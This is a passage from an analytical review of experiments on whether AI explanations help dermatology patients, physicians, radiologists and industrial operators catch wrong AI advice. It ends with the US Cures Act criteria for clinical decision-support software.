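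They have checked only that the sign is present, and it may be common in harmless moles too. Suppose that 80% of melanomas and 40% of unusual but harmless moles are asymmetric. Seeing asymmetry then only doubles the odds of melanoma, for example from 1:10 to 1:5. A dermatologist has a rough sense of these proportions, but a lay person does not. Stated reasons are therefore much less useful as a checklist for readers who don't know what else could produce the same signs.

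Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent written explanation is easier to accept than a heatmap, which the user has to interpret, or similar photographs, which the user has to compare. They propose showing lay people similar photographs because comparison demands active thought. Their results give this proposal little support. Wrong advice lowered performance by 17.0 points with similar photographs and by 14.6 with the prediction alone, the smallest drop for any display in the trial. Including harmless look-alikes among the melanoma photographs would make the comparison fairer, but the researchers did not test this.

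### Were the physicians resilient?

The same trial gave a much harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had an average of six years' experience. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without the patient's age, history or any other information. Ten of the photographs each showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a lymphoma that appears in the skin. The classifier was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 photographs.

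Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was smallest with written explanations, at 17.7 points, and largest with the prediction alone, at about 26. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and written explanations was not statistically significant.

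Wrong advice changed physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and Columbia DBMI compares physicians' expertise to a firewall. This is the trial's most reassuring result, but wrong advice could do little visible harm in this task.

Physicians whose accuracy starts at 11.5% can lose at most 11.5 percentage points. If wrong advice led physicians to abandon a quarter of their correct answers, a group that started at 80% would lose 20 points, while a group that started at 11.5% would lose less than three. Each physician saw so few cases with wrong advice that the trial could easily have missed a loss that small.

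Measuring accuracy also misses most of the ways wrong advice could have influenced these physicians, because they were usually wrong to begin with. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, and a physician first types "ringworm" but changes the answer to atopic dermatitis when the AI suggests it. The physician has followed wrong advice, but both answers are wrong, so accuracy stays the same. A better test would count how often physicians changed their answer to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

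The physicians were also slow to adopt correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 80%. They therefore put the correct diagnosis first in at most about 41% of the cases where the AI was right. Counting all three of their answers, their accuracy with AI was about 60%, so they often seem to have added the AI's suggestion further down the list. This is a sensible way to use uncertain advice, but it may also mean that they were cautious about all advice rather than good at recognising wrong advice.

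### Counting deferential users

Xu and colleagues also measured deference directly. They call participants deferential if they gave no right answers on the two photographs that the AI got wrong. This is a reasonable measure for lay people, because someone with their average unaided accuracy who ignored the AI would get both photographs wrong only about 9% of the time (0.303²).

For physicians, the measure mostly reflects how difficult the task is. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such photographs wrong 78% of the time (0.885²). The researchers would still classify that physician as deferential.

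The definition also weakens another of the trial's findings, also reported by Zewe, that the people who are worst at the task alone are the most likely to defer. Deferential lay people had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. Some of this gap follows from the definition, because people who are bad at recognising melanoma are more likely to get any two photographs wrong, with or without advice. The conclusion may still be true, but establishing it would require data on how often people changed their answers.

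Another 320 participants, all medical students, did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is the trial's best evidence that training protects against wrong advice, because both groups saw the same kind of cases. But it has the same flaw, because weaker diagnosticians are more likely to fail on those photographs unaided.

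Another reason for caution is that the researchers selected photographs so that the classifier would be right about 79% of the time, although its average accuracy across the four main conditions was only 48% on its own test data. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an assistant that was right 47% of the time widened the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin. They take this as a sign that physicians may adopt wrong suggestions when the assistant is poor and the cases are difficult.

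Text did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text. Physicians whose confidence tracks their accuracy can better decide which patients to refer to a dermatologist. For lay people who received wrong advice, text made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

Specialists may get more from explanations than either group. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists had an accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, averaged over right and wrong advice. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms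 raised their confidence and trust.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Radiologists responded more favourably to text in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 real cases from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis in their own words.

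GPT-4 wrote the advice in three formats, and each radiologist saw either one format or no advice.

| Format | Radiologists | Average length | Advice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 24 | – | – |
| Short answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | 65% (top diagnosis) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 189 words | 80% |

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those without advice (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer, although that confidence interval (0.3 to 14.2) barely excludes zero. Neither the short answer nor the ranked list significantly improved accuracy over no advice.

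The short answer also included some reasons. In the printed example, three sentences connected the scans of a woman with an eye tumour to a probable cancer. The comparison is therefore closer to brief versus detailed reasons than to reasons versus none.

The name of the best-performing format, "chain of thought", is also misleading. The printed example gives the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists the findings that support it. These written reasons come after the diagnosis, so they cannot have produced it, though a radiologist can still check them against the scan.

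### Did the reasons help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step (chain-of-thought) explanations helped radiologists judge GPT-4's advice, so that they followed more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice. The data support the claim about correct advice, but support for the claim about incorrect advice depends on which format the chain of thought is compared with. The table gives the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

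| GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons | Short answer | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, reasons wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, reasons right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed the advice as often with a chain of thought as with a short answer. The extra 126 words of reasoning did not appear to help them reject bad advice, but the chain-of-thought figure comes from only four cases and 23 radiologists, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

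The second row is stronger evidence against the researchers' interpretation. If radiologists were judging the advice by its reasoning, they should have followed a correct diagnosis less often when the reasons given for it were wrong. That happened with the short answer and the ranked list, but with the chain of thought they followed the correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasons were wrong. Perhaps they knew the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

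GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the group that saw the chain of thought would have done better by copying every answer. These radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but they found the right diagnosis in at most about 37% of those cases. Given how often they followed correct advice, a higher rate would have put their overall accuracy above GPT-4's 80%. Many of their rejections therefore replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which is of limited use to a patient.

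### How much came from better advice?

Part of the chain of thought's advantage over the short answer comes from its being right in one more case, 16 of the 20 against 15. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, and in the cases with wrong advice they answered correctly at most about 37% of the time. One more correct suggestion in 20 cases would therefore raise a group's accuracy by roughly 3 to 4.5 points, depending on the case, which is about half of the 7.2-point difference.

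Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct in each case. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the short answer. Better advice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Part of the rest could come from radiologists' greater willingness to accept correct advice when it came with longer reasons.

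The researchers also compared the formats using only the cases in which all three were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was then 95.8% with the ranked list, which had been the worst format in the main analysis, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the short answer. The advantage of the chain of thought was no longer significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which GPT-4's support made the biggest difference.

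The comparison is also very small. The percentages are consistent with only eight of the 20 cases remaining, and accuracy was so high that the advice must have been right in nearly all of them. Radiologists without advice were right 77.6% of the time on these cases. The result shows that format matters little when the advice is right and the case is fairly easy, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the reasons help when the advice is wrong.

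Differences between the groups of radiologists could also have contributed, since each format had only 23 to 30 people. The researchers report that the advantage over the short answer was no longer significant at the usual threshold after they adjusted for experience and computer skills. The article is unclear here because it gives the same 7.0-point difference for two separate comparisons.

### Why the ranked list did badly

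The contrast with the ranked list is much larger. Radiologists followed its top diagnosis in 80.0% of cases when the diagnosis and reasons were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything not on it. They cite psychological research in which people tend not to notice when branches are missing from diagrams of possible faults. If this is right, there is less reason to hope that showing several possibilities will make clinicians reason actively. The "judicial" explanations described earlier, which did better, gave arguments for and against a diagnosis.

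However, the 80.0% does not measure influence alone, because the researchers count any match between the radiologist's diagnosis and GPT-4's as following the advice, even if the radiologist would have given the same answer without it. The wrong cases also differ between formats. The ranked list had a wrong top diagnosis in seven cases, and the chain of thought was wrong in four. For the woman with the eye tumour, the chain of thought gave the correct diagnosis, ocular melanoma, but the list omitted it and put metastatic carcinoma first. Many radiologists might have written something like "metastatic cancer" for her without any advice. Comparing these figures with how often the control group gave the same wrong answers would show how much of the agreement was due to the advice.

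Lack and colleagues make the opposite prediction about chains of thought. They argue that text that resembles human deliberation encourages people to treat a system as a thinking colleague, and that people will then defer to it if they also believe it is more competent than they are. They cite research in which explanations increased trust even though their content was random. In the radiology trial, radiologists were no more likely to follow wrong diagnoses with the chain of thought than with the short answer. This counts against a strong version of the argument when applied to specialists, who may not regard a language model as more competent than themselves. The lay people in the dermatology trial responded much more as Lack and colleagues would expect.

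### Comparing the trials

The two trials seem to give opposite advice about written explanations, but they differ in more than their users.

| | Lay people | Primary care physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Melanoma or harmless mole | Name a skin disease from a photograph | Name a disease from scans and a short history |
| Author of the text | GPT-4V, explaining another model's diagnosis | GPT-4V, explaining another model's diagnosis | GPT-4, explaining its own diagnosis |
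| Compared with | Prediction and confidence | Prediction and confidence | Short answer, usually with brief reasons |
| Wrong advice per person | 2 of 12 | About 2.5 of 12 | 4 to 7 of 20 |

How much it helps to reject wrong advice depends on the task. A lay person choosing between two options is automatically right after rejecting the wrong one, whereas a radiologist or physician must still find the right diagnosis among hundreds. Accuracy therefore falls whenever a lay person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, but it may not change when a physician follows wrong advice, because the physician's own diagnosis may already have been wrong.

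The displays also differ in a way that matters even more for automation bias. Among lay people, the damage appeared when text replaced a bare prediction. The radiology trial had no bare-prediction display, since even its short answers usually contained some reasons. If a few plausible sentences are enough to persuade a reader, both the short and long formats would have had this effect, and the trial could not have detected it.

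Expertise probably explains part of the difference. Readers who cannot recognise the disease themselves have less evidence apart from the text, so they must judge the diagnosis partly by how reasonable the text sounds. To confirm this, researchers would have to give the same cases and displays to people with different levels of training, and choose cases that all of them can often diagnose correctly without help. The comparison between physicians and medical students used the same cases for both groups, but the cases were too hard for either.

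### Deliberately flawed advice

In another randomized trial, physicians received deliberately flawed advice from a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that they showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even with a state-of-the-art model. The paper gives no figures for the effect, so its summary is evidence that language models can mislead physicians, but it doesn't show how often they do.

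This conflicts with a broad claim that medical training makes people resistant to wrong advice. It does not necessarily conflict with the dermatology data, because physicians there had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Researchers who plant errors can choose cases that physicians normally diagnose correctly, which makes a fall in accuracy easy to see. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors, and a trial with many of them overstates how often users would get wrong advice in practice.

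Van Zyl also cites 2025 reviews reporting that automation bias is more common under time pressure and affects even highly experienced practitioners. The radiologists had no time limit, and the dermatology participants worked online with nobody waiting. Both trials may therefore have given users more opportunity to catch errors than a busy clinic would.

### Making users judge first

One proposed remedy is to make people form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing because they make it harder to accept an answer without thinking about it. In the version Zewe describes, the user enters a diagnosis, and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

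Xu and colleagues describe their results as clear evidence for having the clinician judge first. The share of deferential participants was higher when the advice came first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and 19 points among physicians who saw text. The increase among lay people was not statistically significant. The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The preprint's text gives no significance test for the physician figure, which also relies on the definition of deference that works poorly for physicians.

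Final accuracy did not depend on the order in either group. For lay people, the difference was half a percentage point. According to the preprint's abstract, wrong advice led to worse outcomes when it came first, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

Judging first also does not protect people from persuasive text they read afterwards. Lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 points when text supported a wrong answer. This drop is measured against answers they had given without AI, so it presumably comes from the half who judged first, since the others saw the advice from the start. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant in the previous section, also gave their own answer first. They usually abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake.

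Late advice may also be less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they saw them afterwards. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may dismiss a better one, so giving advice late may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In the dermatology trial, though, physicians who had already answered still gained a great deal from the AI. They may have been more willing to change their minds because the task was so difficult and they knew they were guessing.

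Judging first also takes time, because the AI cannot speed up a reading that the radiologist must finish before seeing its diagnosis. But it keeps the radiologist practising. Van Zyl describes a study of endoscopists who had used AI extensively to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without it, their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 22%. An independent first judgement is a plausible way to maintain the skill, but whether it would prevent such a decline is unknown.

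Software can compare a clinician's recorded first answer with the AI's, which is perhaps the most practical advantage of recording it. Xu and colleagues propose showing a short explanation in routine cases and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician and the AI disagree. They also suggest asking another person for a second opinion when the AI's advice would substantially change the clinician's assessment.

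Suppose a clinician and an AI system each make the right choice between two options in 80 of 100 cases, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 32 cases. A second clinician who reviews all of these will see 16 of the first clinician's 20 errors. In the other four cases, the first clinician and the AI agree on the wrong answer, so nobody reviews it. Real errors are seldom unrelated, since a misleading scan can lead both to the same wrong answer, so more than four would probably go unreviewed. The hospital would also have to find time for 32 extra readings, half of them for cases the first clinician had already got right.

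## Operators in factories and control rooms

Suppliers of industrial AI present explanations mainly as a way to win operators' trust. Beyond Limits, which sells such systems, claims in *AI Transparency* that when a system can show how and why it made a recommendation, "experienced operators are more likely to trust and adopt the technology". Its product displays a "cognitive trace", which the company describes as a step-by-step explanation of the system's reasoning. The article recommends short, practical explanations for operators, and details of models, data sources and confidence levels for process engineers.

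The article cites no experiment to support the claim about trust. The claim is also about adoption rather than better decisions. Beyond Limits says workers must learn when to question or override the AI, but treats this as a training matter.

The Siemens white paper *The Rise of Industrial Explainable AI* claims that explainable AI "has already proven its efficacy in academic disciplines" but has received little attention in manufacturing. It draws on interviews with 36 experts and decision-makers, 21 of them from Siemens. Interviews can show what experts hope for from explanations, but not whether workers make better decisions with them. A more useful study, an experiment in a Siemens factory, compared workers who had explanations with workers who did not.

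### How control-room work differs from diagnosis

Unlike a radiologist, who judges a fixed image, a control-room operator watches a process that keeps changing, partly in response to the operator's own actions.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, notes that sensors record temperatures, pressures and flows every few seconds or milliseconds, and that each value depends on earlier ones. A single reading therefore means little without its trend. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) describes how operators plot several sensors on one chart and infer from the pattern why the process is moving in a certain direction.

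Many processes also respond slowly. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, use the engineering term "time constant" for this delay. If an operator changes a setting once, then in the simplest case the share of the eventual effect that has appeared after time *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

where τ is the time constant. With a time constant of two hours, 22% of the effect has appeared after half an hour and 63% after two hours. An operator who sees little change after half an hour and increases the dose again may overshoot badly.

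The operator's actions also make it harder to tell whether the AI was right. Suppose a model forecasts that a copper plant will recover less metal over the next few hours, and the operator adds a chemical to prevent this. If recovery then holds steady, either the forecast was wrong or the chemical worked, and the trend looks the same in both cases. A medical diagnosis is easier to check, because making it does not change the disease and a later biopsy can usually show whether it was correct.

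One fault can set off many alarms, and the operator must decide which to deal with first. Many plants run around the clock with crews working in shifts, so an operator may take over a process that is still responding to a change the previous crew made. An AI explanation that lists the important sensors may reflect the effects of that change, but not why the crew made it.

Inspecting finished products is simpler. The inspector judges a still image of one item, and nothing the inspector decides will alter the item.

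### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an inspection experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample averaged 13.8 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. Of the photographs, 28 showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component.

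Workers saw each photograph next to a picture of a faultless board, as they do in their normal work, and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. Workers in one randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

In a parallel experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. They too saw either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap. The table shows average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless items people passed and the share of defective or diseased ones they caught.

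| | Workers, score alone | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps helped workers whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, which was not clearly true of the heatmaps in the Michigan trial. Heatmaps did not slow the factory workers, who spent about five seconds on each board in both groups. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

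The result for wrong advice was statistically significant but is based on few cases. The AI's error rates imply that each worker saw only five wrong predictions, two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers followed an average of 0.7 of these five with the score alone and 0.2 with heatmaps. On the other 195 boards, heatmaps prevented about ten mistakes per worker, so most of the extra correct decisions came from workers overruling the AI less often when it was right.

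Radiologists with heatmaps also followed correct predictions more often, by 9.7 percentage points, but they overruled wrong ones less often, by 6.9 points. Their AI was also wrong on five images, so the drop in overruling amounts to about a third of an image per radiologist. It could be due to chance, and the article's main text reports no significance test for it. If the drop is real, heatmaps would still raise overall accuracy whenever the AI is right in more than about 42% of cases, and in the experiment it was right in 90%.

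The radiologists did better with heatmaps because they raised fewer false alarms, not because they caught more lesions. The reported figures imply that they wrongly identified a lesion in about 32% of clear X-rays with the score alone and 23% with the heatmap.

In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues write that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, and they call their results "consistent across different settings". Overall accuracy improved in both settings, but the claim about overruling is true only of the factory.

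The conditions were also favourable, since the factory AI was wrong on only 2.5% of boards. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study that found a gain of only 1.5 points, and from their description it seems to be the Michigan trial. They suggest that the biased models in that study may have reduced participants' trust. If so, workers who saw more AI errors might also benefit less from heatmaps.

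Defects were also more common than on a real production line, appearing on 14% of boards. The researchers argue that this probably had little influence because both groups saw the same images. That keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but people who see a defect only once in a thousand boards may look less carefully at the areas a heatmap marks or leaves unmarked.

### Reasons that are cheap to check

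Senoner and colleagues argue that explanations help because experts can compare them with their own knowledge, and so confirm a right prediction or overrule a wrong one. This works only if the explanation is verifiable, meaning that checking it takes less effort than doing the whole task again.

Suppose a board has 40 components and comparing one with the reference picture takes a quarter of a second. A full check takes ten seconds, twice as long as workers actually spent on a board, while checking one marked spot takes a quarter of a second. If dust has caused a false alarm, the worker looks at the marked spot, sees dust and no missing part, and approves the board.

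Expert knowledge may matter less in this task than the researchers expected. When they repeated the factory task with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Someone who knows nothing about electronics can still see that a part is present in one picture and missing from the other.

This could also explain why the radiologists responded differently to wrong advice. They had no picture of the same chest without a lesion. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, and a marked patch may contain a blood vessel or the edge of a rib that looks much like one. A second look may not be enough to tell them apart, and a CT scan takes far more time and money. But the two experiments also differed in their participants, images and heatmap methods. Withholding the reference picture from some of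 the factory workers would test this explanation more directly.

Even on a factory line, only some of the AI's decisions are easy to verify. A mark makes an alarm easy to check, but when the AI passes a board, the worker still has to search the whole board to confirm that nothing is wrong.

Marks can also discourage that search, so workers may miss a fault outside the marked spot. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) tracked participants' eye movements as they looked for faults in moulds. When shown marks, participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the fault less often, although individuals differed widely. The researchers conclude that explanations can discourage people from putting effort into their own analysis.

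*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers, reports that heatmaps can improve performance but quite often have no effect or even make it worse. Heatmaps helped less often in tasks focused on the image than in tasks focused on the AI. The Siemens task focused on the image, so a plant manager should not expect such a large benefit by default.

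An easy check is also of little use if it does not settle the question. A missing component makes a board defective, so a worker who confirms that it is missing can reject the board. Lay people in the dermatology trial could confirm that a mole was asymmetric, but asymmetry is much weaker evidence for a diagnosis. Checking a gauge after reading "vibration has reached 9" falls between these two cases. If the gauge shows that the reading was wrong, the operator has good reason to doubt the alarm. If the reading was right, the cause could still be a worn bearing, a loose mount or an unbalanced fan.

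### Predicting a hidden forecast

The EXPLAIN project ran from 2022 to 2025 and tested explanations with 14 control-room operators at two Swedish industrial sites. Eight worked in copper mining, where flotation separates copper minerals from crushed ore. The other six made paper pulp in a digester, which cooks wood to remove lignin, the substance that binds its fibres. One model forecast the flotation process, and another forecast the pulp's Kappa number, which indicates how much lignin remains.

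Operators saw the forecast on a dashboard, and a chart of how accurate past forecasts had been. A coloured grid showed how important each sensor was to the forecast. Operators could also view any sensor's readings over time and see which moments had received the most weight.

The researchers tested whether operators understood the model by covering a new forecast with a piece of paper. The operators could see everything else, and had to point to where the hidden line would go and say how many units the value would rise or fall. This is a version of the prediction test for faithfulness from the first section, but the result also depends on whether the operator understands the explanation.

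Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators used the explanations to make their prediction. These four had also shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session. The rest looked at the sensors they use every day and predicted the process as they normally would. The group sizes do not match the six and eight participants that Brorsson and colleagues report elsewhere, so the counts may be slightly off.

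Predicting what the plant will do is sensible, but it spoils a test of whether operators understand the model. If copper recovery is about to fall and the model forecasts a fall, an operator who ignores the explanation and one who understands it perfectly will both answer "fall". Their answers will differ only when the model is wrong. If the model instead forecasts a rise, the operator who predicts the process will still answer "fall", while the one who understands the model will answer "rise".

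Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that future tests include a balance of correct and incorrect forecasts. Incorrect forecasts would also make the tests more relevant to safety, because an operator who can see from the explanation why the model predicts a rise, and knows why the prediction is wrong, is well placed to reject it.

In the test, all eight flotation operators had trouble finding the information they wanted on the dashboard. Follow-up questions showed that it lacked sensors they normally consult. The sessions took place outside the control room for safety reasons, so they could not show how operators would use the explanations while running a process with alarms sounding.

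### Importance mistaken for cause

Zhang and colleagues analysed the interviews from the same sessions and conclude that feature importance alone did not meet the operators' needs. Most operators did not understand the importance grid at first glance. Once they did, it was useful for choosing which sensors to look at first, but few could work out why a sensor got its score.

Operators who knew less about AI commonly assumed that a sensor important to the forecast was a cause of the predicted change, so some were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. The latest Kappa value is a good guide to the next one because the process is slow, but Kappa does not cause itself. Operators think about a plant in terms of causes because their job is to change it. An operator who reads the grid this way might adjust a setting that has no effect on the problem, like the engineer who cools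 the oil to save a worn bearing.

More surprisingly, most participants wrongly thought the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results. A few believed it could intervene in the process, for example by changing the dose of a chemical. The model could only forecast. The plants already had many automatic controls, and operators seem to have assumed that the new system was another. This belief could make operators passive, as Zhang and colleagues warn, because someone who thinks the system is already correcting a fault has no reason to act.

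Some operators also mistook the ranges on the chart of past accuracy for the limits within which the process should stay. Operators generally did not use the chart, even after the researchers explained it. Yet past accuracy is a better reason to believe a forecast than any importance score, as Oh and Jin's argument about prediction implies.

Some operators understood the grid but thought the model gave weight to the wrong things. For flotation, the inputs included the day of the month, which operators do not consider when they think about the process. Such objections are useful to developers, because a forecast that depends on the date could be relying on a pattern that will not last.

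Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations inspire more trust when they feature the variables operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations". Displaying familiar sensors is a good idea if the dashboard presents them as information about the plant. Presenting them as the model's reasons would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful, and would hide oddities in the model's reasoning that an experienced operator could spot.

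The EXPLAIN Project guidebook adds that designers should evaluate a model's performance separately from the quality of its explanations, and warns that operators often do not distinguish the two. An operator may therefore reject a good forecast because the grid is confusing, or trust a poor one because the grid is clear. A few operators said they would trust the model less if its predictions did not come true. Because operators constantly adjust the process, even good predictions will sometimes not come true, and these operators might then dismiss the explanations too, even if they are faithful.

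### A simulated formaldehyde plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that more closely resembled an emergency. It simulated the control room of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 47 participants were graduate students of chemical engineering, although the reported group sizes, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48.

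Both groups had an alarm list, diagrams of the plant and on-screen procedures for each alarm. The AI group had one extra panel, which showed the root cause of a predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm sounded. It also showed a shortened procedure and an exact value for the control that the participant had to set by hand. The cause and procedure came from a probability model that experts built from knowledge of the plant, and the value came from an agent trained by trial and error in the simulator.

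Participants faced three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. Participants had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and meanwhile reduce the power of a pump to slow the fall in pressure.
- A temperature control failed, and adjusting the cooling water did not help. A supervisor sent a field operator to fix the fault while the participant kept the reactor from overheating amid a flood of alarms.

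On average, the AI group reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms, kept closer to the prescribed control settings and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

The AI group's advantage shrank in the alarm flood, the hardest situation, where their accuracy fell and their workload rose. The recommended value kept rising and falling, so participants had to keep adjusting while dealing with the alarms. More explanation would hardly have helped, because they already lacked the time to carry out the advice.

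Reports of the experiment conflict on two important points. The published article's abstract says that AI increased situational awareness (participants' grasp of what was happening in the plant), but its results section says awareness was lower with AI. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the support system, warns that awareness may decrease as operators come to depend on the system's guidance. In the published results, the group with AI performed better overall, but in the results section of a preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the group without AI did. Both versions report the faster responses and lower workload, so these findings are safer to rely on.

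The experiment did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The AI group received the root cause, the procedure and the control value together, so any of them could have produced the faster recovery. Separating the two effects would require a third group that saw the recommended action without the cause. Participants who rated the AI as more explainable had better situational awareness on one measure, but this correlation could arise because those who understood the plant better found the panel easier to follow.

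The experiment also could not measure overreliance, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended value as the best available and counted any departure from it as human error. Participants who followed the panel without thinking would have scored well. One participant relied on the written procedures instead and failed, but still gave the AI a higher trust score than another participant who had followed it. The researchers suggest that the participant who failed believed the AI would have led to a better outcome. This mismatch between rating and behavior is another sign that trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do.

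### What carries over from clinical trials

Of these industrial experiments, only the one at Siemens measured how people responded to wrong advice with and without an explanation, and its workers inspected still images. Conclusions about control rooms therefore have to rely on clinical trials and Skitka's simulated flight task, and some of those findings transfer better than others.

The findings on errors of omission should apply well to operators, because the students in Skitka's study did much the same job as an operator with an alarm system. The persuasive effect of fluent text probably applies to operators during unusual faults, because even someone with 20 years' experience may be in a similar position to the lay people in the dermatology trial when the plant has a fault it has never had before. For everyday faults, the operator is more like a specialist and has better grounds for rejecting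 a bad explanation.

The size of these effects does not transfer from clinicians to operators. An operator can sometimes test advice by making a small adjustment and watching the response, which a clinician reading a scan cannot do. This protects well against bad advice when the process responds within seconds, but much less when it takes hours. Operators also use the same system for months, so they have more time than trial participants to learn where it tends to fail, although their own interventions make it harder to judge how often it was right.

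Researchers could use the formaldehyde simulator to test whether explanations help operators notice wrong advice. The system would misdiagnose a failure of the main nitrogen supply as a fault in the pressure control. Operators who followed its advice would keep adjusting the nitrogen flow by hand while the pressure continued to fall. One group would see only the recommended action, and another would also see the supposed cause. Seeing the cause might prompt operators to check the nitrogen supply and discover the mistake, or it might convince them that they need not check. The time each group took to switch to the backup would show which effect was stronger.

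## The US test: whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation

The experiments do not settle whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. In the United States, however, an explanation can already determine whether clinical software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and must clear or approve some of them before companies can sell them. Software that falls outside the definition is not subject to this oversight.

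Congress drew the boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Images and signals: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or general medical information such as studies and guidelines.
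3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

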